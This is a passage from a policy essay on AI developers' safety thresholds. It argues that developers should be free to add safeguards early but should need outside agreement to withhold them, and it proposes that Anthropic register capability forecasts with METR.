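These are good arguments for letting a developer add safeguards before a threshold is crossed. They are much weaker arguments for letting it use its judgment to withhold safeguards, as Anthropic did when it treated 16 staff members' answers, after follow-up, as grounds for clearing a model. A policy could let anyone with authority overrule a reassuring score but require new evidence and an outside reviewer's agreement to overrule a worrying one. The FDA has more freedom than this, since it can approve a drug that missed its endpoint, but unlike an AI developer it doesn't profit from the product it is judging.

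One-way discretion has a drawback, which Anthropic described in February. Because the company had acted out of caution rather than on proof, it had a weak case for asking other companies and governments to act too. Frequent false alarms would weaken that case further, and could tempt a developer to adopt lighter safeguards so that triggering them is less of a burden. Clearer thresholds would help even if developers remained free to act early.

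Forecasts could become part of the evidence without removing that freedom. METR saw Anthropic's predictions for a future model but could not publish them. If Anthropic gave METR such predictions on a fixed date, along with the figure that would count as a doubling, METR could later report how accurate they were without revealing the methods behind them. OpenAI's team did something similar with its registered forecasts of GPT-5.4's misbehavior.
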